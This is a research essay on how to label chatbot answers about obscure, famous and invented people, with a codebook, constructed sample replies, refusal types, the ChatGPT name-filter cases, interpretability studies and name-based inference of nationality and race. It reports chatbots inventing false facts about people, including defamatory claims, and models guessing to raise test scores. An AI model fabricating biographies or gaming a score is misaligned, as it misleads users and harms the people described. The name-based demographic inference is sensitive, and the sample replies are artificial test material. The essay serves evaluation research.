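To judge accuracy, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel check only whether a reply uses a real term in the sense Wikipedia gives it, and they deliberately ignore other factual errors. Quarmby has no Wikipedia article, so this check could not be applied to her. If she had one, a reply that correctly called her an engineer and then invented a prize for her would pass.

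The UNREAL label also covers both claims that something is fictional and claims that it doesn't exist. One sample reply, from Llama 2 7B, describes the comedy show *Sherman's Showcase* as "a fictional TV series" and states that there is no comic book series called *Showcase*. The second statement is false, but the first could just mean that the show's stories are made up.

Merging response types also affects the published rates. The paper gives 5% to 9% as the rate at which models falsely denied real terms, but the table behind that figure counts each check separately, and its errors include real terms that a model accepted but used in the wrong sense. The published totals imply that GPT-3.5 denied only about 3% of the real terms and Llama 2 70B about 5%.

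### Four questions about each reply

None of these schemes separates all the replies that an obscure name can draw. The codebook below is a synthesis of them, and nobody has yet tested it as a whole. For each reply, a labeller answers four questions in order:

1. Content: does the reply say anything specific about the entity, apart from whether it exists?
2. Existence: does the reply treat the entity as real, call it fictional, deny that it exists, or make no claim?
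3. Truth: is each specific claim true, false, true of another entity, or only inferable from the name?
4. Doubt: does the reply express doubt, and about which claim?

Specific content is any claim about the bearer of the name that could be wrong, such as an occupation, a nationality, a date or a work. "Quarmby is a Yorkshire surname" is about the name, and "many people keep a low profile online" is about people in general, so neither counts. Repeating a description from the question doesn't count either. Whether or not the reply contains specific content, the labeller also notes whether it declines to give information and whether it asks the user anything. If the reply declines, the labeller adds a further label for the reason.

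Most replies that describe someone only imply that the person is real, and the labeller should record that as a claim of existence. Counting only direct statements would miss many errors. The six main models in Jung and Gonen's test failed to abstain in 16.2% of cases when asked whether an invented concept existed, but in 33.4% when asked what it meant. "I have no record of her" is not a claim about existence, because it concerns only the chatbot's own information.

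Labellers should answer the questions on content and existence before looking up whether the name is real, because a labeller who already knows that a name is invented may easily read "I have no record of her" as a denial that she exists.

The labeller should first ask whether someone who had seen only the name could have made the claim. If so, it is a name-based claim, even if it happens to be true. This follows Li and Shi's rule for recognition. The labeller then judges whether the remaining claims are true by comparing them with the facts that the tester collected while checking the names, and looks for a namesake before treating a false claim as an invention.

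Labellers should not treat the collected facts as a checklist. Li and Shi considered scoring each reply by how much of the reference answer it covered, but kept that score only as a diagnostic because it penalises a model that gives other correct facts about the person. If a chatbot mentions a report by Quarmby that isn't among the collected facts, the labeller should look for it.

Some claims about obscure people can't be checked, such as that Quarmby enjoys gardening. A tester measuring recognition can safely give no credit for these, but counting them as fabrications would overstate how much a chatbot invents. They need a separate mark, "unverified", so the tester can report the fabrication rate both with and without them.

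A hedge applies only to the claims it qualifies. In "She is a retired bridge engineer, though I'm not sure which county she worked for", the hedge covers only the county. In "I think she was a bridge engineer in the north of England", it covers both her profession and the region. A general warning that chatbots make mistakes could accompany any reply, so the labeller should note it without treating the individual claims as hedged.

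### How the answers combine into types

The recorded answers then determine the response types:

| What the labeller recorded | Type |
|---|---|
| No specific content or existence claim; the reply declines | Refusal |
| No specific content or existence claim; the reply asks the user something | Clarifying question |
| No specific content or existence claim; the reply does neither | Other non-answer |
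| A true claim that goes beyond the name, without doubt | Correct fact |
| A specific claim, with doubt about it | Hedged answer, right or wrong |
| A claim that is only inferable from the name | Name-based guess |
| A false claim, without doubt | Fabrication |
| A claim that is true of a different real entity | Wrong-entity answer |
| "Fictional" or "does not exist", about a real entity | False fiction claim |

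"There is no such person" belongs in the last row because it amounts to calling a real person's name made up. Claims that a person is fictional vary in strength and kind, so recording "fictional" and "does not exist" separately still allows a finer count later.

Labels also depend on the name's existence status. A claim about an established fictional entity counts as true if it is true in the story. For example, "a detective in Baker Street" is a correct fact about Sherlock Holmes unless the reply presents him as a historical person.

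Several rows can apply to one reply. "Going by the name, she may be British" is both a name-based guess and a hedged answer. "She is probably the cellist in Bristol" is a hedged answer and also a wrong-entity answer, if the question was about the engineer.

### Several labels, or one

Recording every label that applies to a reply is safer than choosing one. Su and Cardie (2026) did this in *Knowing but Not Showing*, which tested ten models on 1,000 questions, more than half of them ambiguous. Because a reply can both answer and ask, their judge recorded separately whether each one contained a refusal, a clarifying question or an answer. Typically over 95% of replies contained an answer, but only 80% to 95% contained an answer and nothing else. A single label for a mixed reply would have omitted either the answer or what came with it. The paper also describes refusals and clarifying questions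 as rare, which is hard to reconcile with the lower end of that range, so the exact share of mixed replies is uncertain.

Another solution is a separate label for mixed responses, such as the "mixed or partial answer" label that Che and Li include in the instructions for a second judge model. The judge then doesn't have to choose a single type for a mixed response, but a refusal followed by the right answer gets the same label as a refusal followed by an invented answer.

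Separate labels also let a tester decide later whether a denial counts as abstention, because the abstention rate can be calculated either way from the four recorded answers. That isn't possible if the file records only "abstained". However, separate labels take more work to assign, and their shares add up to more than 100%.

A chart or a headline figure may still need exactly one label per reply. In that case the following steps, taken in order, will give one:

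1. If the reply calls a real entity fictional or non-existent, label it a false fiction claim, and add "hedged" if it expresses doubt about this.
2. Otherwise, if it has specific content, label the sentence that says who or what the entity is. A false claim in that sentence outweighs a true one, and both outweigh a claim that is only inferable from the name.
3. Otherwise, label it a refusal if it declines, a clarifying question if it only asks, and an other non-answer if it does neither.

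If a reply lists alternatives without favouring any of them, the labeller goes straight to the last step.

Fiction claims come first because they are the easiest to miss. A chatbot that calls someone fictional often also apologises for having no information, and its reply would otherwise be counted as a refusal. The rule that specific content takes priority over a refusal comes from Che and Li. It makes sense here because a reader who asks about Quarmby can still come away believing that she is a novelist, whatever disclaimer came before. The rule for alternatives follows Haas and colleagues, who grade a list of candidates as not attempted unless the reply settles on one.

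Limiting the second step to one sentence is a compromise. If any false detail made a reply a fabrication, long biographies would nearly always count as fabrications and short ones much less often, even if the chatbots were equally reliable. But under this limit, a serious falsehood later in the reply, such as an invented criminal conviction, doesn't affect the single label. It appears only in the full set of labels, which is a good reason to publish that set along with the single label.

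Putting refusals before clarifying questions is more arbitrary. But many refusals end with a routine request for more context, and counting those as clarifying questions would overstate how often a chatbot detects ambiguity.

### Ten replies

The replies below are all constructed. Ilse Quarmby counts as an obscure real person, and Odile Thrapsby is a name invented for the test.

| Reply | What the labeller records | Single label |
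|---|---|---|
| "I have no information about Ilse Quarmby, but she may be an English novelist." | Declines; treats her as real; "novelist" false, "English" inferable from the name; doubt about both | Hedged answer, wrong |
| "Ilse Quarmby is possibly a minor character in a novel." | No other content; calls her fictional; doubt about that | False fiction claim, hedged |
| "She is a retired bridge engineer. I can make mistakes, so please check important details." | Treats her as real; true claim; general warning only | Correct fact |
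| "I have no record of anyone called Odile Thrapsby." | No content; declines; no existence claim | Refusal |
| "Odile Thrapsby is a housemaid in *The Moonstone* by Wilkie Collins." | Calls her fictional; false claim about a real novel; no doubt | Fabrication |
| "Ilse Quarmby is a British woman." | Treats her as real; true but inferable from the name; no doubt | Name-based guess |
| "Ilse Quarmby is the engineer who designed the Humber Bridge." | Treats her as real; "engineer" true, the rest false; no doubt | Fabrication |
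| "Do you mean Ilse Quarmby the engineer or Ilse Quarmby the cellist?" | Treats both as real; one description true of her, one of a namesake; asks | Clarifying question |
| "Quarmby is a Yorkshire surname." | No content about the bearer; no existence claim; neither declines nor asks | Other non-answer |
| "I can't find her. She may be a private person, or a character in a little-known book." | Declines; "fictional" is one of two possibilities; doubt about both | Refusal |

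In the example of a refusal followed by a guess, the chatbot declined to answer, guessed an occupation and inferred a nationality, but only the occupation determines the label. If it had guessed "engineer" instead of "novelist", the label would be "hedged answer, right", even though the guess could have been lucky. Repeated samples would help separate luck from knowledge, because a chatbot that gives a different occupation each time is evidently guessing.

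The replies "Possibly a minor character in a novel" and "a private person, or a character in a little-known book" are similar in wording but get different labels, because the first gives fiction as the only explanation and the second gives it as one of two without choosing between them. Some labellers will disagree with this division, so the full record of both replies keeps the mention of fiction.

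The answer that gives a correct fact with a warning would still count as a correct fact if the warning came first. It would count as a hedged answer if the chatbot wrote, "I believe she is a retired bridge engineer, but I'm not certain." Haas and colleagues would grade both versions as correct, which is reasonable for a test of knowledge but doesn't record how sure the chatbot sounded.

For Odile Thrapsby, the refusal is the right reply. The reply that calls her a housemaid in *The Moonstone* is harder to label. She is not a real person, so a label that recorded only whether the chatbot accepted her existence would count this reply as a success. But the novel has no such housemaid, so the reply would give a user a false belief about a real book. A chatbot could correctly answer "That name seems to be made up" without inventing a character. The single-label steps have no category for this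 answer, so the tester should add "correct denial" for invented names.

"Ilse Quarmby is a British woman" is true and confident but shows no knowledge of her. Counting it as a correct fact would give the chatbot credit for what it could infer from her name. When the chatbot asks about the engineer and the cellist, it evidently knows of both women, but the question's single label is a kind of non-answer. A tester who wants to measure recognition should use the full record to give it credit.

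## Refusals: what triggers them and how to tell the kinds apart

When a chatbot declines to describe someone, the labeller should also record why. This can be difficult, because a chatbot might decline to describe Ilse Quarmby for three unrelated reasons. It may have no facts about her, it may follow a rule against discussing private people even if it has facts about her, or separate software may stop the reply before it reaches the user.

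A tester who counts these kinds of refusals together can easily misread the total. If a company tightens its privacy rules, refusals about obscure people will rise even though the model can recall as much as before. Web search should reduce refusals that come from missing knowledge, but it won't remove a privacy rule or a filter.

| Kind | Typical wording | What stops the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusal | "I don't have any information about Ilse Quarmby." | The model can't recall anything about her |
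| Policy refusal | "I can't share personal details about private individuals." | A rule from training or the system prompt |
| Filter block | "I'm unable to produce a response." | Software outside the model |
| Unexplained refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Unclear from the wording |

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) define a knowledge refusal as one that cites a reason such as a lack of information or database access, not a safety concern. They detect these refusals by searching replies for common phrases. Their definition depends on the stated reason, which may not be the real cause.

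### The reason a refusal gives

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts refusals in three layers, using ideas from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what people do with language, such as making and declining requests. A labeller first decides whether the reply delivers all, part or none of what the user asked for. If it delivers none, the labeller records the reason given. The last layer covers the refusal's form, meaning whether it is explicit and whether it includes an apology, a hedge, an offer of other help or any of eight further features.

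The scheme sorts refusals into four kinds by the reason given. A bare refusal gives no reason. A capacity-based refusal cites an inability, such as a lack of knowledge, tools or access. A policy-based refusal cites the model's own rules or programming, and an ethics-based refusal describes the request as harmful, improper or illegal. Labellers ignore phrases like "As an AI" because they don't explain the refusal. If a reply gives several reasons, labellers choose the one closest to the words that refuse.

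Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed on the reason every time. A judge model, GPT-5.5, matched the final human label for 72 of the 77 refusals among them. But every prompt was a harmful request, and across 16 models 70% of refusals were ethics-based and only 1% were capacity-based, meaning that they claimed a lack of knowledge or ability. At that rate, only about one of the 77 refusals would be capacity-based, so we can learn very little from the agreement figures about how well the scheme works for obscure names.

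Trying it on some constructed replies exposes several problems:

| Reply about Ilse Quarmby | Probable label | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I have no information about her." | Capacity-based | None |
| "I can't search the web, so I can't look her up." | Capacity-based | Same label, but the obstacle is a missing tool |
| "My guidelines don't allow me to discuss private people." | Policy-based | None |
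| "Describing her would invade her privacy." | Ethics-based | Same concern as above, but a different label |
| "Which Ilse Quarmby do you mean?" | Bare refusal | It is a clarifying question |
| "I don't know her, but she may be a novelist." | Partial compliance | The scheme records no reason |
| "She is a character in a novel." | Full compliance | The claim is false |

The four reasons work fairly well for replies that only decline. The scheme works less well for other replies, because its first layer sorts them by whether they complete the task, not whether they are true. That makes sense for harmful requests, where a false answer is still an attempt to comply. Here, the labeller should first identify refusals with the codebook in the previous section, and can then add the reason.

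It would help to label missing knowledge, missing tools and privacy separately, and to use the privacy label however the reply words that concern. The labeller should also record every reason given. For the reply "I have little information about her, and out of respect for her privacy I can't speculate", a labeller following the closest-reason rule would record the privacy concern but not the admission that the chatbot has little information.

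### When a filter blocks a name

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT replied "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat if the name David Mayer appeared anywhere in a prompt, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. The same thing happened when someone asked it to read "reyam divad" from right to left. 404 Media got the same error with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain.

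The cause was almost certainly outside the model. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's API or on its test site for developers. OpenAI then said one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" Mayer's name and kept it out of responses.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists six names that had this effect:

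| Name | Background |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023, after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor who complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert who had written about how to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
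| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor who never asked for a block |
| David Faber | CNBC news anchor with no known complaint |
| David Mayer | Many people have this name |

Journalists tested some possible explanations by trying other names. The New York Times had cited work by Turley and Zittrain in its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but the names of other writers cited there caused no error. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation, and his name caused no error either.

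Ars Technica traced the filter to Hood's complaint, which OpenAI resolved in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. It inferred that complaints about invented claims explained the other names too. Techdirt called this speculation. The inference seems reasonable for Turley but has little support for Zittrain or Faber. OpenAI wouldn't discuss individual cases, but a spokesman said that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, according to The New York Times' *Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?* (2024). A filter can therefore enforce a privacy policy, so the place where a block happens is worth recording separately from its motive.

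OpenAI unblocked Mayer's name in early December 2024. The New York Times found that Hood, Turley, Zittrain and Faber still triggered the error that week. Later in the month, Turley (2024), in *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, asked whether people might have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. Later tests of these names are hard to find, so it is unclear whether or when OpenAI removed the other blocks.

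When The New York Times asked ChatGPT why it had been unable to say Mayer's name, it replied, "I'm not sure what happened there!" A model has no access to a filter that acts on its output, so a tester can't find out why a name was blocked by asking the model.

A filter block can also disappear from the results, because a script that collects replies may treat the error as a network failure and try again or drop the name. In the study by Li and colleagues, 2% of API requests returned an error that indicated a safety filter, and the researchers left these cases out of their scheme. A tester should save the exact error message and report such cases as filter blocks.

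### Follow-up questions that separate the causes

Asking the same question about a famous person helps narrow down the cause of a refusal. If a chatbot declines to answer both "Who is Ilse Quarmby?" and "Who is Marie Curie?", the cause is probably the form of the question or the system prompt. If it declines only the question about Quarmby, the refusal could still come from a lack of information about Quarmby or from a rule protecting private people.

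Asking about an equally obscure village helps distinguish missing knowledge from a privacy rule, because a village has no privacy to protect. If the chatbot says it has no information about the village either, missing knowledge is the more likely cause of both refusals. Giving the chatbot a paragraph about Quarmby to summarize also supplies the missing knowledge, but a strict privacy rule may still cause a refusal.

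| Follow-up, each in a new conversation | If knowledge is missing | If a privacy rule applies | If a filter blocks the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question about a famous person | Answers | Usually answers | Answers |
| Same question about an obscure village | Often declines | Answers if it knows the village | Answers if it knows the village |
| Summarise a supplied paragraph about her | Answers | May decline | Stops |
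| Sort a list of names that includes hers | Sorts it | Sorts it | Stops |
| Original question through the API | Declines | Usually declines | May answer |

When a question asks for a particular detail, the comparison question about a famous person has to ask for the same detail. A chatbot that gives Curie's birthplace but refuses to give a living film star's home address probably has a rule about addresses. If it also refuses to give Quarmby's address, we can't tell from that refusal whether it has information about her.

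These follow-ups are based partly on the ChatGPT case and partly on reasoning about what effects each cause should have, and nobody appears to have tested them as a set. Running them on every refusal would be slow, but a random sample of 50 refusals per model would give a rough idea of how often the stated reason matches the cause.

### How a model comes to refuse

A model can refuse for lack of knowledge only if it has some internal sign that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in Gemma 2, a family of small models that Google released in 2024. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

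A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break such a list into a small number of active features. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. For each one they calculated a separation score:

separation = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

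Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. Some features, mostly in the middle layers, had high scores for all four entity types. The best "known" feature was active on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*, and the best "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

The researchers then tested whether these features affect refusals. They changed the model's internal numbers while it read a question:

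x_new = x + α · d

Here x is the original list of numbers, d is the direction that corresponds to a feature, and α is the strength of the push. Pushing towards the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost all of the 100 questions about unknown entities of each type, and also made it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Pushing towards "known" slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously refused to discuss.

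The push was about twice the size of the model's normal activity, so the result shows what the feature can do, but not necessarily what it does in ordinary use. The reverse experiment provides better evidence. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write in the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

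The process seems to work roughly as follows. Early layers combine the parts of a name. In the middle layers, features respond to whether the name is familiar. If it is, attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, carry stored facts about the entity to the place where the answer begins. The "unknown" feature weakens those heads and, in the chat version of the model, also makes a refusal more likely.

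Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar mechanism in one of its Claude models. As *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarizes it, the model refuses by default, and features that respond to known entities suppress the refusal. If those features respond when they shouldn't, the model invents an answer. Anthropic's researchers could produce both refusals and invented answers by manipulating these features.

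This would explain why a slightly familiar name can be riskier than a completely unknown one. Suppose Quarmby's name appears in the programmes of 50 engineering conferences that say nothing else about her. The name may be familiar enough to prevent a refusal, but the model has almost no facts about her, so it fills the biography with typical details. If so, fabrication should be most common for moderately well-known names. The Gemma experiment can't test this because it dropped the entities most likely to combine a familiar name with few known facts.

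### The Bielik models

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested how four Polish Bielik models answer questions about names at different levels of fame. The models have between 1.5 and 11 billion parameters, so they are far smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. For people, the prompt was "Who is [name]? Answer in one sentence," in Polish.

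Before the model produced any of its answer, Brzezinka measured how concentrated its internal activity was. If aᵢ is the activity of one unit in a layer, that unit's share of the total is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

and the concentration is Σ pᵢ². The result is high when a few units account for most of the activity. Brzezinka also used a related measure, entropy, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers. These are the results for athletes across the four models:

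| Comparison | Better of the two activity measures | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Famous and obscure real | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure real and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |

A score of 1 means the measure separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. But these scores come from the best layer, and picking the best layer raises the score even when there is no real difference between the groups. With shuffled labels, the activity measures reached about 0.70 one time in 20. The lowest score for separating obscure real athletes from invented ones could therefore be due to chance, but the scores for famous athletes are far too high for that.

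So the models' internal activity is a very good guide to whether a name is familiar, but it is poor at separating unfamiliar real names from invented ones. Even the classifier's better scores on that comparison may come partly from how the invented names are spelled.

Brzezinka then collected five answers from each model about each athlete, 2,520 in all. Two were refusals, one was hedged, and the other 99.88% were direct assertions, although 1,680 of the answers were about athletes who were obscure or didn't exist. The largest model gave both refusals, one about an obscure athlete and the other about an invented one.

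The instruction to answer in one sentence probably discouraged refusals, and Brzezinka didn't test Bielik without it. But Gemma-4-12B, a Google model of similar size, often refused the same questions. It refused all five times it was asked about 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The smaller Gemma model in the comparison never refused all five times for any name. The Gemma counts rely on keywords and the Bielik counts on a judge model, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

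The most likely explanation is the training that turned each model into a chatbot. Bielik has an internal signal of unfamiliarity that a researcher can read, but its training doesn't seem to have taught it to act on that signal. A low refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that the names are familiar to a model, because the model may rarely refuse even when a name is unfamiliar.

For the famous athletes, familiarity with a name did not guarantee correct facts. The smallest model's activity separated them from invented athletes at 0.95, but the model described none of the 42 correctly in all five answers. The largest model did so for 19. A more lenient standard, which forgave omissions and cut-off answers but not major invented achievements, raised the counts to 6 and 33. The smaller models typically identified the person correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship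 that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Claude models did all the grading, so a gap in their knowledge of Polish sport could have affected these counts.

Most testers can't see inside a commercial chatbot, but they can get some of the same information by repeating a question and comparing the answers. Brzezinka had a model group each set of five answers by meaning, then calculated how much they varied, where zero meant all five agreed. The largest Bielik model averaged 0.26 for famous athletes, 0.97 for invented ones and 1.29 for obscure ones.

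### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A chatbot may also withhold an answer because the question is ambiguous. Itai and colleagues investigated whether ambiguity and missing knowledge lead to abstention in the same way inside a model. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one phrase. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, and adding "2006" before "film" makes it clear. To test missing knowledge, they replaced *Pride and Prejudice* with an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*.

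From 64 pairs of each kind, they calculated an abstention direction:

r = average activity on questions to abstain from − average activity on answerable questions

They scaled the ambiguity direction to a standard length, then added it to or subtracted it from the activity of Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, while it answered 128 new pairs. In the middle layers, adding the direction made the model abstain more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions had no clear effect. In one example, the model had confidently given a wrong date for a bill about the Pledge of Allegiance. With the direction added, it replied with a question about which bill the user meant.

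The two directions overlap slightly. Their cosine similarity was 0.16, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated, while the similarity for random directions was within about 0.02 of zero. Pushing along the ambiguity direction also changed how often the model abstained on questions about invented entities. The model therefore seems to represent ambiguity and missing knowledge mostly separately, which is a reason to count clarifying questions separately from refusals.

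However, the experiment can't show whether the ambiguity direction produced more clarifying questions or more plain refusals, because the judge model used the *AbstentionBench* instructions, which put clarifying questions and "I don't know" under one label. Adding a direction also made the model abstain on some questions it should have answered. Every unknown entity was invented, so the experiment provides little evidence about obscure real people. The only other model tested, Llama-3.2-3B, is also small.

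### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Training can leave a model guessing even if the model can detect unfamiliar names. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that score "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining whenever p is above zero.

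When wrong answers carry no penalty, a model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers at random scores higher than one that declines every time. It can expect about ten right answers, along with about 3,640 wrong ones. To fix this, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers.

The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows what would maximise a score, not how much developers care about that score. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined far more of Epoch AI's questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, though their developers face the same public benchmarks. Plausibly, scoring is only a pressure, which some companies resist more than others, but then we can't use the argument to predict which models will guess.

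Some developers also use scores that reward refusals. Ferrando and colleagues quote Google's technical report on Gemma 2, which states that training data encouraging refusals improved the models' scores on factuality measures. A model like Bielik may guess simply because its training included too few examples of refusals. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model learned to guess or never learned to refuse.

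The argument is also about short answers, while "Who is Ilse Quarmby?" invites a whole biography. A model could learn to guess dates on a test and still decline to describe a stranger, or the habit of guessing could carry over to biographies. The best test would be to train two copies of one model on the same questions, penalising wrong answers in only one copy, and then ask both open questions about matched obscure and invented names. If scoring is the main cause, the copy trained without penalties should invent far more biographies.

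## Hedged answers and guesses drawn from the name itself

A chatbot that has no information about Ilse Quarmby can still guess at her background from her name. "Ilse" is mainly a German and Dutch first name and "Quarmby" comes from Yorkshire, so "she may be British, with German family" is a sensible guess that anyone could make without having heard of her. "I believe she was an engineer, though I'm not sure where she worked" sounds just as tentative and is easily confused with such a guess, but it includes a detail the model seems to have recalled.

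Whether a reply expresses doubt and where its content comes from are separate matters, so all four combinations occur:

| | Recalled fact | Guess from the name |
|---|---|---|
| With doubt | "I think she was a bridge engineer." | "The name suggests she may be British." |
| Without doubt | "She is a retired bridge engineer." | "She is a British woman." |

Partial knowledge can produce a genuine hedge. If Quarmby's newspaper interview appeared once in the training text, a model might retain her profession but not her employer. Asked ten times, it would probably answer "engineer" nearly every time but name several different counties. A guess from the name relies only on what the model has learned about other people with similar names, so it can occur even if Quarmby never appeared in the training text.

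"The name suggests a Nigerian academic" combines two guesses with very different support. Some names are far more common in Nigeria than anywhere else, so a name can be good evidence for "Nigerian", but no name means "academic". The chatbot may guess the profession from the kinds of people with Nigerian names who appear in its training text, or from the kinds of people users ask about.

A chatbot can also guess correctly without knowing anything about the person. If 80 of every 100 people with a certain kind of name are Nigerian, a chatbot that answers "Nigerian" for all of them will be right 80% of the time. NameRank therefore gives no credit for facts that a chatbot could guess from the name. A correct employer or report title is much better evidence that the chatbot knows something about the person.

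### What models can infer from a name

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 7,534 names in Latin letters, with a list of 99 nationalities to choose from. The model chose the right nationality for 75.9% of the names, and for 77.6% when it reviewed its first answer. The best of six older methods, a classifier trained on about 60,000 labelled names, was right for 48.1%.

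With the plain prompt, the model got 1,831 names wrong in one run, but for 788 of these (43%) it chose a country in the right region. The paper reports that 86.2% of wrong answers had the right region, but that figure also counts answers with the right nationality. Some errors are hardly errors, such as "British" for someone labelled English. But guessing from a name can fail people whose names suggest a different nationality. The model called the Kenyan Santokh Singh Matharu Indian and the Cameroonian Francis Zé French.

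Voter records are better evidence about little-known people, since most voters are private individuals. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) tested Gemini 3.0 Flash on 10,000 voters each from Florida and North Carolina, with equal numbers of self-described White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Given a voter's full name and county, the model chose the right category for 83.8% of voters in Florida and 83.5% in North Carolina.

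The usual method in American research is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census tables of surnames with the racial make-up of an area. A version that also uses first and middle names reached 78.0% and 78.4%. A January version of *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) compared Gemini with surname-only BISG, which reached 68.2% in Florida. The newer comparison, with the full-name version, is fairer because Gemini also saw full names, and it cuts Gemini's advantage in Florida from about 16 points to 6.

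Without the county, Gemini's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point in each state. With the surname alone, it fell to about 70% in Florida and 68% in North Carolina, so first and middle names carry much of the information.

Other models did less well. Dasanaike ran 35 of them on smaller samples from four states. Thirty beat surname-only BISG in every state, but only Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, beat the fuller version in all four. More reasoning could reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 mini got 73% of a balanced sample right with reasoning off but only 33% with reasoning set high, when it labelled 91% of the sample White.

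Accuracy also depends heavily on how distinctive a group's names are. These are Gemini 3.0 Flash's results on several tasks:

| Task | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Indian politicians in reserved seats: Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe | 2 | 99.2% |
| Florida voters: race | 4 | 83.8% |
| Landowners in Bihar, India: caste category | 4 | 75.3% |
| Lebanese voters: religious sect | 7 | 66.5% |
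| Village council heads in Rajasthan, India: caste category | 4 | 57.7% |

Names often carry caste markers in Bihar but often lack them in Rajasthan. In Lebanon, Gemini identified 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics. Even in Florida, it identified 92.3% of Hispanic voters but only 72.8% of Asian voters. Where groups share names, models tend to choose the largest group too often.

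To check whether models had memorized voters, Dasanaike shuffled first-and-middle names and surnames within each racial group to create full names that matched nobody in the voter files. In North Carolina, Gemini classified 84.5% of these synthetic names correctly, compared with 82.0% of real ones. In Florida, the figures were 84.2% and 83.2%. Gemini was evidently inferring race from the parts of the name. A few of the synthetic names may belong to people elsewhere, but that could hardly explain the result.

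### From classifying names to describing strangers

In all these tests the model had to choose from a list. A user who types "Who is Ilse Quarmby?" isn't asking for a nationality, and the chatbot can decline to answer. No published study seems to test whether skill at classifying names leads commercial chatbots to describe strangers, so the link is an inference.

A name is a fairly strong clue to nationality. Biographies usually open with a nationality and an occupation, so a model that begins one has to supply a nationality almost at once, and the name suggests a likely one. The rest of the sentence then follows from that choice: "Nigerian" makes some occupations, cities and universities more likely than others. The result reads smoothly because every detail is typical.

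A scoring penalty that stops a model from inventing birthdays could still reward it for guessing nationalities from names. Under the rule described earlier, which takes off three points for a wrong answer, a guess that is right 77.6% of the time earns about 0.10 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

The nearest direct evidence comes from Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They made up 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes. To control how closely surnames predicted these attributes, they set each one from the surname with probability ρ and otherwise drew it at random. They trained small models, of 100 million to one billion parameters, on biographies of these people and to answer "I don't know" about people the models had not seen.

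The researchers then asked about 5,000 unseen people whose names came from the same distribution. As ρ rose, the models refused less often, and larger models did no better. This is good causal evidence that a link between surname and attribute can undo training to refuse. But the biographies were artificial and the models were tiny by current standards, so the size of the effect in a commercial chatbot is unknown.

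Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and three other large models on SimpleQA. They measured how often the things named in the question appeared in the same Wikipedia articles as the things named in the model's answer. When they appeared together more often, the models rated themselves more confident and repeated the same answer more often, even when it was wrong. This part of the study concerned associations in general, not personal names.

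Repeating a question can therefore reveal a guess if the answers vary, but consistent answers don't rule one out. A chatbot that calls Quarmby British five times out of five may have learned that she is, or may be inferring it from her name each time.

Famous namesakes can also influence a guess. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Does This Name Remind You of?*, had GPT-4.1-mini recall up to eight famous people with the same or a similar name, then used the most common nationality among them as the guess. Accuracy on the 99 nationalities rose to 81.7%. The method gave some people the wrong country because they had better-known namesakes. This apparently happened to Guillermo Cerda, a Mexican whom it labelled Chilean.

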